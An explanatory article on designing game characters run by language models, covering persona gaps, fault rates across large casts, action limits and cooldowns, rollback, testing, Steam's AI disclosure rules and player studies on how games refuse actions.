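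Deleting the history would also break the pattern, but the character would then forget what had happened. FRVR describes characters in *Oblivion* who run into a room, talk to somebody, start a fight, leave, come back and start talking again. Players may find this funny in a game from 2006, but it is less funny when the character is supposed to remember them.

### Gaps in a persona

A three-sentence persona can't cover everything that might happen to a character in 40 hours of play, so the model has to fill the gaps. In the prototype that Mian and colleagues cite, from *Toward Dynamic NPC Interactions* (2025) by Stojanov, Kouzelis and Spantidi, the characters filled them with violence. The review reports this in one sentence, with no example of a prompt and no figure for how often the characters became violent, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of how common the problem is.

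This probably happens because the model draws on stories in its training data. If a persona describes a gruff ex-soldier without specifying how he responds to insults, the model may have him draw his sword, as such characters do in many stories.

The gap can also produce something the designer likes. In *Demonstration of MANA* (2026), a developer shaped a *Minecraft* character called the Fletcher only by having it hunt animals such as pigs, without describing a personality in words. The researchers asked the Fletcher and a cowardly Farmer to choose a gift for the player. The Fletcher argued, as a hunter might, that a feast needs good game, an opinion nobody had written for it.

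But the model produced a general policy from the demonstration that applied to more than pigs. The Fletcher would approach and hit any peaceful creature nearby, but ignore hostile ones and carry on with its current task. Under this policy, it could slaughter the player's own livestock on a farm, or keep working next to a creeper, a monster that explodes.

A persona is more efficient if it focuses on the situations where a wrong guess by the model would do the most damage. For the ex-soldier, "You answer insults with words and fight only if somebody attacks you" would be more useful than a paragraph about his childhood. Making the persona much longer would not completely solve the problem, since one team in the 2025 dialogue contest found that irrelevant background made function calls worse.

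### Rare faults in a large cast

A fault that almost never happens in a single conversation can be nearly certain in a town. Suppose a game has 100 characters, each makes 50 decisions, and each decision has a 0.1% chance of producing an unwanted action. The characters make 5,000 decisions in total, so the expected number of unwanted actions is:

100 × 50 × 0.001 = 5

The chance of at least one is:

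1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

The figures are illustrative, and the second formula assumes that the decisions are independent. For a single character, the same formula gives 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. A tester who follows only Marta will therefore usually see nothing wrong, even though the town almost always has a problem. To bring the whole town's chance of a problem below 5%, the studio would need a fault rate of about one in 100,000 decisions.

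Real faults are unlikely to be independent. A character may repeat its own mistakes, and characters who share a model and a set of rules may all make the same one. Suppose the average rate is still 0.1% but unwanted actions come in runs of ten. The town still averages five unwanted actions, which is half a run, so the chance of seeing any drops to roughly 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Most playthroughs would then have none, and the rest would have ten or more. This makes the fault harder to find in testing, and the average understates how bad the affected playthroughs are.

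The calculation also gives every unwanted action the same weight, so a trivial one, such as selling an overpriced horseshoe, counts as much as killing a merchant needed for a quest, which can end a playthrough. The designer should estimate the rate separately for actions that can do lasting damage.

### A welcome surprise or a fault

Unplanned play is easier to detect than to judge as good or bad for the game. Microsoft Research's *Players, creators, and AI collaborate to build and expand rich game narratives* describes how the team behind *DejaBoom!*, the village mystery with the repeating day, used GPT-4 to turn records of play into a graph of the strategies that players tried. The team then compared it with a graph of the story the designer had intended, and counted anything that appeared only in the players' graph as emergent. The comparison shows a designer where players departed from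 the plan, but a clever solution and a ruined quest can both count as emergent.

To tell them apart, a designer can ask whether the player is able to understand what happened, respond to it and recover from it.

The player must be able to discover the reason for an event, though not necessarily at once. A betrayal may be better if it makes sense only later. When Kade turned on Flora in the simulated town, the threat listed the fires Flora had set, so an onlooker would have known why. Raganvad's wars against his own faction had no reason that a player could discover.

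To respond, a player needs something useful to do inside the game, such as arguing, fighting, paying or running away. A player whose companion attacks a guard can call the companion off if the game has a command for that and the guard survives long enough for the player to use it. Editing Raganvad's file is also a response, but to a software fault rather than to an event in the game.

A game can recover without undoing the damage. A player can lose a shop or an ally and still have a good time, as long as the loss doesn't make the rest of the game impossible without the player's knowledge. The silver key example doesn't meet this condition because the player might play for ten more hours before learning that the final chapter is closed.

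In the version Pagliarulo described, the skooma merchant's death seems to fail all three tests. The player finds a body, has no obvious way to learn who killed him or why, and can't continue the quest. Bethesda could have kept the killing and made it a small murder mystery by having the addicts talk about what they had done and letting another dealer in the next town take over the merchant's part in the quest.

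Players also differ in how much disruption they enjoy. The GamesBeat essayist wanted a game in which another character would take over the main quest if the player neglected it, but guessed that most players would be furious. The essayist suggested letting players switch the original Radiant AI settings back on. A player who did so would have accepted that a merchant might die, but would still need to know that the merchant's quest could no longer be completed.

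## Limits, recovery and testing

The skooma merchant in *Oblivion* died although nobody had broken a rule. Checking each attack on its own wouldn't have saved him, because the game let characters fight. Designers can protect a quest or a shop in other ways, by restricting what a character can request, slowing the character down, undoing the damage, or finding the fault before release.

### Different actions for different roles

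A smith needs to sell things and a guard needs to arrest people. If the game offers "arrest" only to guards, Marta the smith can shout at a customer but can't jail anyone.

CHIM, a mod that connects language models to the characters of *Skyrim*, offers all its actions to every character by default. *MinAI*, MinLL's guide to an add-on for CHIM, describes a setting called "restrict_nonfollower_functions". It stops characters who aren't followers (companions who travel with the player) from using actions that make sense only for followers, such as searching the area for loot. Players can also switch off individual commands or remove them completely.

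Limiting a character's actions also prevents some good stories. For example, an innkeeper can't quit her job and join the player if she no longer has the action that would let her.

Role limits also don't stop a character from using a permitted action when it shouldn't. Guards in MinAI can arrest the player, set a bounty for anything from disrespect to murder, and clear a bounty in response to persuasion or a bribe. A player who commits murder may therefore talk a guard into clearing the bounty. A designer could let ordinary guards clear only small bounties and leave murder to the captain, but players would then try to persuade the captain.

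MinLL warns that the AI can be "uncooperative or unreasonable" but gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the setting helps. MinLL has since stopped maintaining the add-on and recommends another mod, SkyrimNet.

### Caps and waiting times

A cap limits how often a character can do something, and a cooldown makes the character wait before doing it again. In MinAI, players can give any command a cooldown that grows with each use and returns to its original length after a long enough break.

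Suppose Marta has to wait two minutes after giving away her first sword, and the wait doubles each time:

wait after gift n = 2 × 2^(n−1) minutes

Without a cooldown, a player with a trick that gets a free longsword every two minutes could collect 30 in an hour. With this cooldown, the player gets five in the first hour, at 0, 2, 6, 14 and 30 minutes after the first gift, and the sixth at 62 minutes. The limit would not affect Marta if she gave one knife to a beggar.

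In an online game, the designer has to decide whether all players share one cooldown on Marta's gifts or each player has a separate one. If they share it, one greedy player can use up the gifts for everybody, just as one aggressive character could use up the whole town's allowance of crimes in the CoordX experiments. If each player has a separate cooldown, a thousand players can still take 5,000 swords in an hour.

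Capping how much a character's feelings can change each turn can also slow persuasion. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a game about student life in which a character's liking for the player starts at 20 and has to reach 100. The prompt tells the model to change this number by between −5 and 15 each turn. If the model keeps to that range, the player needs at least six turns to gain the 80 points. A prompt can't guarantee this, so code should enforce the range, for example by cutting a change of 50 down to 15.

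Mian and colleagues found such budgets, on actions or text, in only three of the 42 papers they reviewed. Huang and colleagues expect to need them once many characters act at once, mainly to control costs. They propose limiting each character's text and time per turn, and the number of characters that can act simultaneously. They add that nobody has studied how such limits affect the pace of a game or how alive its characters seem.

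Caps reduce the total damage but don't prevent the first mistake. They are enough for knives, but they don't protect the silver key that the player needs in the final chapter, because Marta can do the damage with a single sale.

### Pausing before an irreversible act

For rare and serious actions, the game can put a delay between the decision and the result. A lord who wants a war might first send an ultimatum that expires in three days. During that time the player can offer peace, and the code can check again whether the war makes sense. This delay rules out surprise attacks. A designer who wants treachery could use a much shorter delay, such as the moment an assassin takes to draw a knife.

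The game can also ask the player to confirm. When the model requests a sale, a small window could show "Steel longsword, 120 gold" with buttons to accept or decline. This would catch an error that current models still make, misjudging whether the player has agreed to buy. Too many windows would make conversations tedious, so they are best saved for expensive or permanent decisions.

A confirmation prompt protects only the person who answers it. A player who has tricked Marta into giving away a sword will press "accept". When two characters deal with each other, there is no player to ask, so the game needs a delay or a rule instead.

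There is little evidence about delays or confirmation. Mian and colleagues counted seven kinds of designer control, and neither method is among them, though some systems may have them under another name.

An older solution is to make a character impossible to kill. *Oblivion* marks certain characters as essential, and they fall unconscious instead of dying. *Skyrim* adds a weaker status, "protected", which lets only the player kill the character. If the skooma merchant had been protected, the addicts could not have ended the quest by killing him, but the player could still have murdered him. Protected status suits characters run by language models well because it guards against a model's bad decisions without taking a choice away from the player.

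Making a character impossible to kill can look silly, as when a man gets up after ten blows from an axe. It also may not be enough, because a merchant who can't die might still leave town, refuse to talk to the player or give away the one item that mattered. The designer can protect items too, for instance with a rule that only the player can obtain the silver key.

### Hiding objects from the model

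Some systems have no fixed list of actions to restrict. *What's the Game, then?* (Jennings, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents GROMIT, which writes new game code during play. If a player combines two spells that no designer combined, GROMIT describes the scene to a language model, which writes code for the result. GROMIT then compiles and runs the code without a developer looking at it.

The description is a graph of the objects in the scene and their relationships. Designers limit GROMIT by removing objects from the graph. If the castle gate isn't in it, the model is unlikely to write code that opens the gate. GROMIT also builds a new graph every time, so a mistake about the scene can't carry over from an earlier graph. But removing the gate from the graph also rules out interactions that players might enjoy discovering, such as melting it with a fire spell.

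GROMIT worked up to 85% of the time when designers had built the game with it in mind, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for Runtime Behavior Generation in Games*, a page by one of its creators. *Lottery and Sprint Arcade* (2026) reports that 4–5% of GROMIT's attempts changed the game in unintended ways. If attempts were independent, a player who triggered 20 new behaviours would have a 56–64% chance of at least one unintended change. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't measure how much hiding objects helps.

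The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the tests were three demonstrations and interviews with 13 game developers, so they reveal little about players. It also distinguishes checking each command from explaining how the commands behave together. A spell that creates water and a spell that freezes it may each be harmless alone, but casting both in a doorway could block the player's way.

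### Prepared lines and fallbacks

The strictest limit is to take the model out of the game before release. *Balancing Game Satisfaction and Resource Efficiency* (Jahangiri and Rahmani, 2024) presents BPST, in which a language model writes each piece of dialogue in several emotional tones. The studio can read every version and delete the bad ones. During play, an algorithm called a pursuit learning automaton picks the tone.

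An automaton of this type keeps a probability for each option and an estimate of how well each has worked so far. After every attempt, it shifts some probability to the option with the best estimate. If Marta has three tones, each starts at 1/3. With a step of 0.1, the probability of the best one rises to 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the other two fall to 0.3 each. If customers respond well to her gruff tone, Marta gradually uses it more often, but she can't invent a discount because the automaton only chooses among her three tones.

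The algorithm chooses in less than a second. Jahangiri and Rahmani report early signs that players were more engaged and satisfied. But like any scripted character, Marta can't answer questions the studio didn't foresee.

Most games that keep the model running still need prepared material for when it fails. If the model takes too long or keeps requesting impossible actions, the game can fall back on a line such as "Come back later, I'm busy" or on a simple behaviour tree.

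The right fallback depends on the character's role. A smith can safely do nothing for a few seconds, but a soldier who does nothing in a battle could be killed. Players may also learn to cause failures on purpose. If very long messages make a guard's model time out, the fallback has to keep the guard at the door.

### Returning to an earlier state

When every limit has failed, the game can go back to a point before the mistake. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, software can recover any earlier state by starting with the original world and repeating the recorded changes in order:

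s(t) = s(0) with changes 1, 2, …, t applied

This works only if the log contains every change, including those that have nothing to do with a language model. If the log omits the player's purchase of bread from a scripted baker, the rebuilt player will have too much gold. The log should also store the results of chance events, such as "the arrow did 7 damage", because repeating "roll for damage" might produce a different number and leave somebody alive who had died. To save time, the game can store a complete copy of the world every thousand turns and repeat only the changes since the last copy.

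Suppose Marta sells the silver key and the player then rolls the game back to the previous day. If the game restores the world but not her memory, the key will be back in her drawer, but she will tell the player that she no longer has it. If it restores her memory but not the world, she will promise the player a key that she has already sold.

Huang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by having the game write each character's knowledge into the prompt from the same files that store the rest of the world. Restoring an earlier version of those files therefore also restores what the characters knew at that point. AI Influence stores characters' memories separately from the saved game, which is probably why the player with the ruler who attacked his own faction had to edit a file by hand.

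A rollback has to restore more than Marta's own memory. The travelling merchant remembers buying the key, a neighbour may have heard about it, and a summary of the day's conversations may mention it. The game also has to restore relationship values, cooldowns and scheduled events. It must discard any answer a model is still writing to a prompt from before the rollback. Otherwise Marta could sell the key again a second after the player got it back.

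Even after a perfect rollback, the model may repeat its decision because it receives the same prompt. Somebody should therefore make a change before the model runs again, such as adding a rule about the key.

### When other people are playing

The operators of an online game can't simply roll it back an hour to recover the stock Marta gave away. If 200 people were playing, they would lose 200 hours of play in total, and most of them have never met her.

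The usual alternative in other software is a compensating change, a new entry that reverses the effects of one mistake. If a cheat got a longsword from Marta and still has it, the game can return it to her shelf. If the cheat has sold it to an innocent player for 100 gold, the game could let the buyer keep it and take the 100 gold from the cheat. If the cheat has already spent the gold, the studio may have to accept the loss. All of this requires a log that identifies each sword by its own number and records every change of owner.

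Some actions can't be undone. Players who hear a secret will remember it and probably post it on a forum. A lord who died in front of 50 witnesses can't just reappear, though the story might explain that he was only badly wounded. Mian and colleagues found no tested solution for keeping a shared world consistent.

### Testing characters that never repeat themselves

Testers usually check that the same input produces the same result. With a language model, Marta may greet the same customer in many ways, and all of them may be fine. Testing conditions that should hold whatever she says is more useful. For example, a sale shouldn't change the total amount of gold, no faction should be at war with itself, and the player should still be able to obtain the silver key. Code can check these conditions after every action in thousands of unattended games.

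Simulated players make it easier to run many test games. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* describes 600 fights against three scripted opponents, with and without a language model choosing the enemies' strategy. Against a balanced opponent, the enemies with the model survived longer and more than doubled their win rate. Against an evasive one, they also won more often, but the fights were shorter. Testing against only one of these opponents would have missed this difference.

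Testing a merchant character requires simulated players who talk, like the difficult player that Gemini 2.5 Flash imitated in the tests with film plots. But simulated players may not think of what real ones do. For example, real people discovered that they could make a lost brother come home by typing in brackets that he had.

How many runs are enough? Suppose a fault has a probability p of appearing in each run, and n independent runs go by without it. A studio that wants 95% confidence can rule out any value of p for which so many clean runs would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where:

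(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Even after a hundred runs without a fault, the true fault rate could be as high as about 3%. To show that unwanted actions occur in fewer than one in 100,000 decisions, a studio would need about 300,000 decisions without one, or 60 complete playthroughs of a town in which 100 characters make 50 decisions each. Because real faults tend to come in groups, the studio would need more decisions than this. Three runs of the same CoordX town had between 0 and 33 crimes, so three or four test runs can be badly misleading.

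When a test finds a fault, developers need to reproduce it. Restoring the game world isn't enough, because the model may answer differently the second time. Huang and colleagues argue that the game has to record every request to the model and every response, so that a replay can reuse the recorded responses. If each request and its response take 20 kilobytes, the 5,000 decisions in that town need 100 megabytes. Huang and colleagues consider storage an open problem.

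Recorded responses are good for testing changes to the game's code. If the designer adds a daily limit on gifts, a replay of last month's conversations shows which gifts the new rule would have blocked. After the first blocked gift, though, the replay is no longer realistic, and the test needs a live model from that point. The next recorded response might have Marta say she is happy to have helped, even though the new rule blocked her gift.

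Recordings also can't test a new prompt or model, because they contain only output from the old prompt and model. A studio has to repeat its live tests whenever it changes either, and the provider may force it to change models. Mian and colleagues give two examples of research systems that depend on model versions that are no longer available, and they found no paper that deals with this problem.

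### What Steam asks of developers

A studio that sells its game on Steam, the biggest online shop for PC games, has to describe some of the game's limits in a questionnaire. It does this before Valve, which runs Steam, reviews the game. According to Valve's *Content Survey*, Valve staff compare the answers with the game and its store page.

Valve added questions about AI in 2024 and revised them in 2026. The new wording, which appears in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, excludes tools that only make developers more efficient. It covers AI-generated content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", whether "pre-rendered or live-generated". A separate item covers images, audio, text and other content that AI creates during play, according to Dark Horizons' *Steam Sets Generative AI Guidelines*.

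A studio with such live content must also explain what guardrails stop its AI from producing anything illegal, as PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports. The requirement dates from 2024, when The Decoder quoted it in full. Players can report games they think break the law, according to GameSpot's *Game Developers Will Need To Disclose AI Use On Steam*.

Marta's conversations would count as live content. The lines in a game like BPST would presumably count as pre-generated, because the model generates them before release, so Valve could review all of them. The guardrail question is about illegal content, so a studio could answer it well even if its game has a merchant who gives away all her stock.

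The rules now affect a large part of the market. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 games, in which 49.9% of October 2026 releases disclosed AI content, up from 1.7% in January 2024. Most of that content could be artwork or translation, so the figure doesn't measure how many games have characters players can talk to.

According to *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games* (Harper, 2026), Valve also began requiring in November 2026 that someone run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before review. Five minutes is very unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand decisions.

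### How limits feel to players

Designers often assume that players want as much freedom as possible. Hsu and colleagues tested something close to this with their student game, in which the player organises a campus festival. They randomly divided 130 people into two groups of 65. One group chose from menus and received scripted replies. The other typed freely to characters run by GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Afterwards the players answered questions on a scale of 1 to 7:

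| | Menus and scripts | Typing and a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of freedom | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Effort of putting things into words | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about the response | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust in the characters | 5.85 | 5.47 |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |

The difference in overall experience is small enough to be chance, but the other five differences are too large for that. Players with the language model felt freer, but they found the game harder to use and trusted its characters less.

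They also reported more mental effort in all seven game tasks. The gap was largest when they designed a poster with a character's help (5.14 against 3.04) and much smaller when they persuaded someone to approve a budget (5.69 against 5.25).

The two groups differed in both how they communicated and who answered, so typing alone may explain much of the effort. Everyone played only once, and players might trust a better model more. Still, the result suggests that freedom alone may not make a game more enjoyable. When Hsu and colleagues asked what to improve, 14 of the 65 players in the language-model group wanted more hints and guidance. A game could show a few suggested replies next to the text box and let players ignore them.

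But tight limits on conversation may make a game less engaging. *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players* (2025) compares three dialogue systems, all using a language model, with 64 players. Fully open dialogue led to longer conversations and more engagement, especially among casual players.

How a game refuses a player's action also matters. ChatRPG v3 is a text adventure in which several language models together act as game master and follow a prewritten story. One of them checks whether the player's action fits the story. The developers came up with six ways to steer a player back to the story and asked five experienced game masters to rank them. They then tested the top three, along with flat refusal, on 12 people who had played tabletop role-playing games.

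Each person first played the adventure for 75 minutes. They then returned to three scenes in which the player tries to get past a puzzle without solving it, deals with a giant spider in an unplanned way, or mistreats a friendly wizard. They saw each scene with all four responses, chose the best and rated every response from −3 to 3. The examples from Marta's shop in this table are only illustrations:

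| Response | In Marta's shop | Times chosen, out of 36 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "You can't have it for 80." | 0 | −2.03 |
| More information | The player notices the price of steel on a notice board | 8 | 1.67 |
| Another character steps in | Marta's apprentice reminds her that the rent is due | 10 | 1.94 |
| Consequences | The player imagines Marta losing the smithy | 18 | 2.19 |

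None of the twelve players chose flat refusal in any scene, and one said it made the forbidden action more tempting. The sample is small, and some players had helped with earlier versions of the game, but the gap between refusal and the other three options is very large. The order of those three is less certain. The game masters, for example, had ranked information first.

The most popular response was also milder than its name suggests. Players usually saw a vision of what their action would lead to, and the game then prevented it anyway. The study therefore doesn't show that players enjoy lasting punishments such as a blood feud.

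None of these responses requires a weaker limit, because the sale at 80 gold fails in all four and only the explanation changes. To explain the refusal, the model needs its cause as input, which is another reason for the game to return more than "Sale failed". Several players also wanted the response to match the size of the offence. A cheeky offer for a sword calls for a remark from the apprentice, while the vision of a ruined smithy should be kept for a player who tries to burn it down.
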